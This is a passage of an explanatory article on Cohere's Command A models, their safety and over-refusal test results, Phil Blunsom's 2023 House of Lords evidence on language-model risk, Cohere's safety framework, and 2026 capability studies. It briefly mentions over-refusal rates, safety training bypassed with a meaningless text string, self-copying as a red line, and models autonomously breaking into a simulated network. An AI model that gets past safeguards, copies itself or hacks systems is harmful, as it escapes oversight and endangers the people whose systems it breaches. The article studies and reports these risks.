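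Cohere also measured whether the model could tell which questions the documents answered. Command A was right on 96% of the answerable questions and 91% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 78% and 95% for the previous model. The new model was therefore much more likely to answer when it should, but its error rate on unanswerable questions rose from 5% to 9%. That rate is a serious problem in medicine or law, where the user may have no other way of knowing that the documents don't contain the answer.

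Neither measure checks whether each citation supports its sentence, or tests the search, because the model received the passages along with the question. In public tests where Command A had to search for itself, it scored about 76%, compared with 91% or 92% in tests that supplied the documents. The search tests used different questions, which often needed several searches, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much error searching adds.

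### Safety tests in the Command A paper

Cohere's safety training and tests focus on five kinds of harmful content: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. By default, the model may give facts about these subjects, such as statistics, but should not encourage or assist harm. Business customers can choose between two modes by changing the instructions that precede every conversation. Contextual mode is close to the default but allows sexual content. Strict mode makes the model avoid all five subjects as well as swearing.

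To test the default behaviour, Cohere gave the models prompts designed to draw out harmful content and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Area | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 89.7 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 87.5 | 98.5 | 33.7 |
| Misinformation | 67.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
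| Sexual content | 63.1 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Self-harm | 61.2 | 90.4 | 69.9 |

Command A gave unsafe answers to nearly four in ten of the self-harm prompts, compared with about one in ten for Claude. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so Command A's rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Cohere reports overall scores of 70.4% for Command A and 80.0% for Claude, and describes them as simple averages of the five areas, but the published figures average 73.9% and 90.7%, a wider gap. Command A still scored far higher than the previous Command R+, which Cohere scored at 30.2%.

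Cohere also states that Command A "significantly outperforms all competitors" in head-to-head safety comparisons. When both answers were safe, the better-written one won, so the result partly measures writing quality, and the table is a better guide to safety.

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so Cohere also measured unnecessary refusals. Command A wrongly refused 1.1% of the prompts in a public test and 7.1% in a harder internal one. For the two customer modes, Cohere averaged the share of acceptable requests that the model answered and the share of forbidden requests that it refused. The averages were 75.4% in contextual mode and 87.5% in strict mode. Given the rates of unnecessary refusal in each mode, they imply that the model refused about 59% of forbidden requests in contextual mode and 85% in strict mode, so the setting alone does not reliably keep a subject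 off limits.

Cohere tested for discrimination by having the model summarise job applicants' CVs, then changing the applicant's race or gender. Changing the gender did not significantly affect the summaries, but changing the race did in about 1% of the tests. The company points out that the search stage, which selects the CVs, has more influence on whether hiring is fair.

The paper's safety tests do not cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so they provide no evidence about catastrophic or existential risk.

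### Command A+ and the newest retrieval models

On 20 May 2026, Cohere released Command A+, a model aimed at governments, regulated industries and operators of critical infrastructure (Cohere, 2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, unlike the licence for Command A's weights. The model supports 48 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Blunsom had by then been chief technology officer for nine months, but Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* lists only Cohere and Cohere Labs as the developers.

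Command A+ is Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model, meaning it has many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. This differs from merging, which averages several networks into one. According to Cohere, Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses 25 billion at a time, which makes it fast for its size. It can run on two H100 chips or one newer B200.

An independent evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), gives Command A+ a score of 37 on a general index of ability, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On a separate test of factual knowledge, Command A+ had the best score of any model for avoiding hallucination (86%) but answered only 9% of the questions correctly.

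The two figures are compatible because the hallucination score measures how often a model declined to answer, out of the questions it didn't get right. Out of 100 questions, Command A+ would get about 9 right and 13 wrong, and decline the other 78. This behavior is sensible if a search system will supply the facts, but less useful to anyone asking the model directly. The test doesn't measure how well the model reads the documents it receives.

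Cohere's newest retrieval models are Embed 5 and Rerank 5, each in a Pro version for quality and a Fast version for speed. Embed 5 can process pages that mix text and images, such as PDFs. Its two versions produce compatible vectors, so a company can use Pro to embed its documents and Fast to embed incoming questions. According to Cohere, Rerank 5 also picks out the most relevant passages within each document. In the leave example, that could give the model the paragraph on carrying days over without the rest of the handbook, though the model would still have to interpret the paragraph correctly and cite it accurately.

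## Evidence to the House of Lords on language model risk, 2023

On 19 September 2023 Blunsom gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining how large language models might develop over the next three years and how the British government should respond. He sat on the second panel that afternoon, which dealt mainly with risks. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Lyric Jain, founder of the counter-disinformation company Logically; and Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group. According to the committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Blunsom introduced himself as an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, "a company that builds large language models and sells them".

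### The question of extinction

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Blunsom whether language models posed a limited or an existential risk, and he put them "in the limited risk space". He took existential risk to mean the extinction of humanity and limited risk to mean "anything less than that", which could still be serious for the people affected. Some extinction scenarios, he explained, involve a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than humans that could use its advantage to destroy them. He did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models" that would require a national response comparable to those for nuclear proliferation or climate change.

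This claim covers only language models, since Blunsom had begun by separating them from AI in general, and he gave no probability or date. It is also ambiguous, because he may have meant either that language models pose no serious threat of extinction or that the threat is too weak to justify that scale of response. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have given the same answer. Blunsom also did not explain why language models fall short of the superintelligence he had just described. The closest he came was a later remark that they do not reason like humans.

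Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the time. He said they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that working out where that piece fitted would be a very big step towards superintelligence.

Russell thought the most important ability machines still lacked was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could plan 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot has to send its motors a command every millisecond, so looking that many steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning at several levels. They decide to attend a committee meeting, for example, and work out the individual movements as they go. Russell thought machines that could plan like this would be far more useful and far more dangerous. Some of his colleagues believed there might be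 as little as five years left to prepare. He expected longer, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

The two professors largely agreed about the models of 2023. Blunsom assessed those models as they were, while Russell also considered what researchers might build with them.

Russell raised another danger that requires no planning or superintelligence, only persuasive language models in very wide use. He said AI systems, which converse with hundreds of millions of people, might gradually make western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. He offered no evidence that this was happening, and the committee did not ask Blunsom to respond to the scenario.

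Lord Young then asked both professors about "unknown unknowns". Blunsom said that researchers had "a very good sense" of where problems such as hallucination came from and that part of their job was to uncover the rest. He added that companies concentrated on how their products behaved, while academic researchers looked at the longer term. Russell worried that people would discover what they had left out of a system's objectives only when it was too late to correct them.

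### Fraud, disinformation and unreliable answers

When Baroness Harding asked about risks over the next one to three years, Blunsom put national security first, including cybersecurity and crime. In the short term he was more worried about generated images and voices than about text. Few people realised that software could produce "perfect replicas of people's voices", he said, and some banks used voices to check customers' identities. People already trust text less than what they see or hear, so he thought the main danger from generated text was that it made larger disinformation campaigns possible.

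Jain said that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent some $10 million to $20 million on its campaign during the 2016 American presidential election, and that experts believed a similar one would now cost about $1,000. Anley was less alarmed about hacking. NCC Group had seen little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it dealt with, and its research suggested that language models made attackers only slightly more efficient and capable.

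Blunsom also worried about unintended harm. Users, and sometimes developers, do not know how a model will behave in a new situation. Blunsom said it is easy to think that models, "because they interact like a human," also behave and reason like one. He expected people to learn the models' flaws with experience, as they had with search engines since the 1990s. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the paid raters in the human feedback study he co-wrote missed most of the factual mistakes in confidently worded answers.

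Blunsom therefore advised against relying on language models for safety-critical decisions, meaning those in which wrong information could seriously harm someone. When Harding called this "a big statement" and asked whether she had understood it correctly, Blunsom said yes. A model might help someone choose shoes, but nobody should rewire a house on its instructions. In medicine, he objected to treatment decisions based on information "coming solely from a large language model". The word "solely" allows for a doctor's judgement, and perhaps for retrieval from trusted documents.

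Blunsom was less consistent about other kinds of AI. He first said that AI in general should not be used for decisions such as predictive policing, where a wrong prediction has real consequences for someone. He later accepted that hospitals could use it to prioritise patients if it had passed stringent tests in many scenarios. Together, these answers suggest that he opposed such uses by default but would accept them if a developer provided enough evidence. Russell pointed out that OpenAI already told its customers not to use its models for high-stakes purposes.

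### Regulation and competition

Russell wanted developers to prove that their models were safe before releasing them, as the builders of nuclear plants must. He proposed red lines, such as a model copying itself, breaking into another computer or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Crossing one in testing would disqualify a model, and crossing one after release would trigger a recall. He had little faith in existing safety training, which his own research group had bypassed with a meaningless string of text and an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower.

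Blunsom's proposals would have required less of developers. He wanted the regulators of safety-critical fields to know which questions to ask about a product that used AI. Because experts were scarce, he said a central body could employ them and share their knowledge with different agencies. He said the country needed a "national capability" in AI, but took no view on whether the body providing it should be a regulator. He said he was "definitely not an expert" on the government's legal powers over national security.

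Blunsom also wanted the government to educate the public about fakes before people fell for them, especially around elections. People needed to understand that a video on TikTok might show something that had never happened.

When asked whether safety rules would hold back innovation, Blunsom said that regulation could help it, for instance by settling ambiguities in intellectual property law. He was also concerned about competition. He said there had been many search engines in the 1990s, but one company now dominated the western market, and neither Britain nor the rest of Europe had a large search engine of its own. He saw many similarities in AI and asked whether governments would want to act differently this time.

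Blunsom said he was speaking "as both a professor and someone who works in industry", and Cohere stood to gain from some of his arguments. It competes with much larger companies, so it would benefit from a more open market, and clearer copyright law would reduce its legal risks. Sector-by-sector regulation would also be easier for Cohere than having to prove a model safe before release. These arguments may still be right. His advice on safety-critical decisions is more persuasive because it went against Cohere's interest in selling to healthcare and other regulated industries. On extinction, he said he was answering "as a researcher and professor", but his answer suited a company that sells language models.

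### How the committee used the evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. It names Blunsom three times in the main text.

Paragraph 103, part of a discussion of whether the government should acquire its own language model, reports Blunsom's view that language models vary in reliability and that any use affecting people's lives should be "heavily regulated". The committee concluded that it was too early to use the models in high-stakes applications such as critical national infrastructure or the legal system, a conclusion close to Blunsom's advice.

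Paragraph 123 lists Blunsom among witnesses concerned about "disinformation [and] election security". He used those words when he answered the chair's opening question by listing limited risks that "people identify". But he expressed concern about both himself later in the hearing, so the paragraph represents him fairly.

Paragraph 151 is more misleading. It quotes Blunsom as seeing no strong existential risk from language models but omits the comparison with nuclear proliferation and climate change, which makes the statement sound more absolute. It also calls him chief scientist of "the LLM firm Cohere", although he had given this answer as an academic. The next paragraph gives Russell's reply, including the 20 years but not the five that some of his colleagues feared.

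The committee's conclusions went further than Blunsom's. In paragraph 155, the committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not do so within a decade. In its summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". Blunsom had said nothing about timing, so his evidence does not support either forecast.

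The committee was more cautious about catastrophic risk, which it defined as harm on the scale of more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage. In paragraph 140, it said that such harm was not likely within three years, or by February 2027, but that it could not rule it out. It also warned that there were no agreed warning signs for such harm.

The committee and Blunsom used the word "limited" differently. The committee took its scale from the government's National Risk Register, in which a limited risk means 9 to 40 deaths, 18 to 80 casualties or tens of millions of pounds in damage. Blunsom used the word for everything short of extinction. The table applies both sets of terms to imaginary disasters.

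| Deaths | Blunsom's term | The committee's term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Limited | Limited |
| 500 | Limited | Significant |
| 5,000 | Limited | Catastrophic |
| All of humanity | Existential | Existential |

Blunsom's answer is compatible with language models causing a disaster that kills thousands or even millions of people, and he did not estimate how likely such a disaster was. Someone who read his answer alongside the committee's table might wrongly conclude that he expected the models to kill no more than 40 people. Russell mentioned that some American security officials feared terrorists would use the models to develop biological weapons, but nobody asked Blunsom about it.

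### Cohere's safety framework

Cohere published its own position, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, on 11 February 2025. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before and said that it was "not focused on speculative risks". Blunsom was Cohere's chief scientist at the time. The framework does not name him, but under it the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe and secure enough to release. Blunsom moved to another post that August, and it is unclear whether the responsibility moved with him.

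The framework divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime, and harmful mistakes in ordinary use. Cohere (2025) rates each possible harm by its likelihood and severity in the setting where a business would use the model. For a model that summarises job applicants' CVs, it rates discrimination as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates material about child sexual abuse as very severe but unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff may do with company systems. Cohere acknowledges that a public chatbot would have a different risk profile.

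This approach makes sense for a model inside a bank, but less so for one that anyone can download. Cohere has released the weights of several models, including Command A+, and people who run them at home have no employer to prevent misuse. Cohere also cannot see how business customers use a model on their own premises, so it relies on them to watch for abuse.

Other developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and treat a model that reaches one as an unacceptable risk without further safeguards. Cohere accepts that long-term risks matter but argues that the research behind such thresholds is immature. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information and neglect the other steps between an idea and an attack, and that they don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere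 therefore bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere's central test, which it calls its "bright line", is that a new model must show no significant regressions from released versions. This should stop safety from getting worse, but it does not require a new model to meet any absolute standard of safety. If the old model gave unsafe answers to four in ten difficult prompts about self-harm, as Command A did, the new one could do the same and pass. A sudden improvement at hacking would not count as a regression unless Cohere had a separate test for it.

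METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nevertheless counts Cohere's framework among twelve published policies of this kind, alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The framework and Blunsom's evidence both put present dangers first, but the framework is company policy and the evidence is one person's spoken answers. There is no known later talk or interview in which Blunsom discusses reliability, evaluation or catastrophic risk, although one may well exist.

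### Evidence from 2026

Russell agreed with Blunsom in 2023 partly because language models could not make long-term plans, and they have since become much better at long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR rates tasks by how long people take to finish them, then tracks the length of task that leading models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America reported that models were weaker where success is a matter of judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Blunsom had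 placed cybersecurity near the top of his list, and Anley's description of the gains there as "small" is out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models breaking into the British institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, by routes that the network's designers had not planted. The later model succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its safeguards were switched off, it faced no defenders and a setup error gave it a head start, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. These results make Blunsom's 2023 answer a poor guide to the models of 2026, although they do not measure the chance of extinction.

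The evidence on biology is more favourable to Cohere's position. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone, which is the comparison Cohere had found missing. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and people with models did tend to get further through the steps. The researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*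 (2026) found a much clearer benefit on computer-based biology tasks, where access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between the two results supports Cohere's warning that good answers on a screen may not translate into success in a laboratory. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for newer ones.
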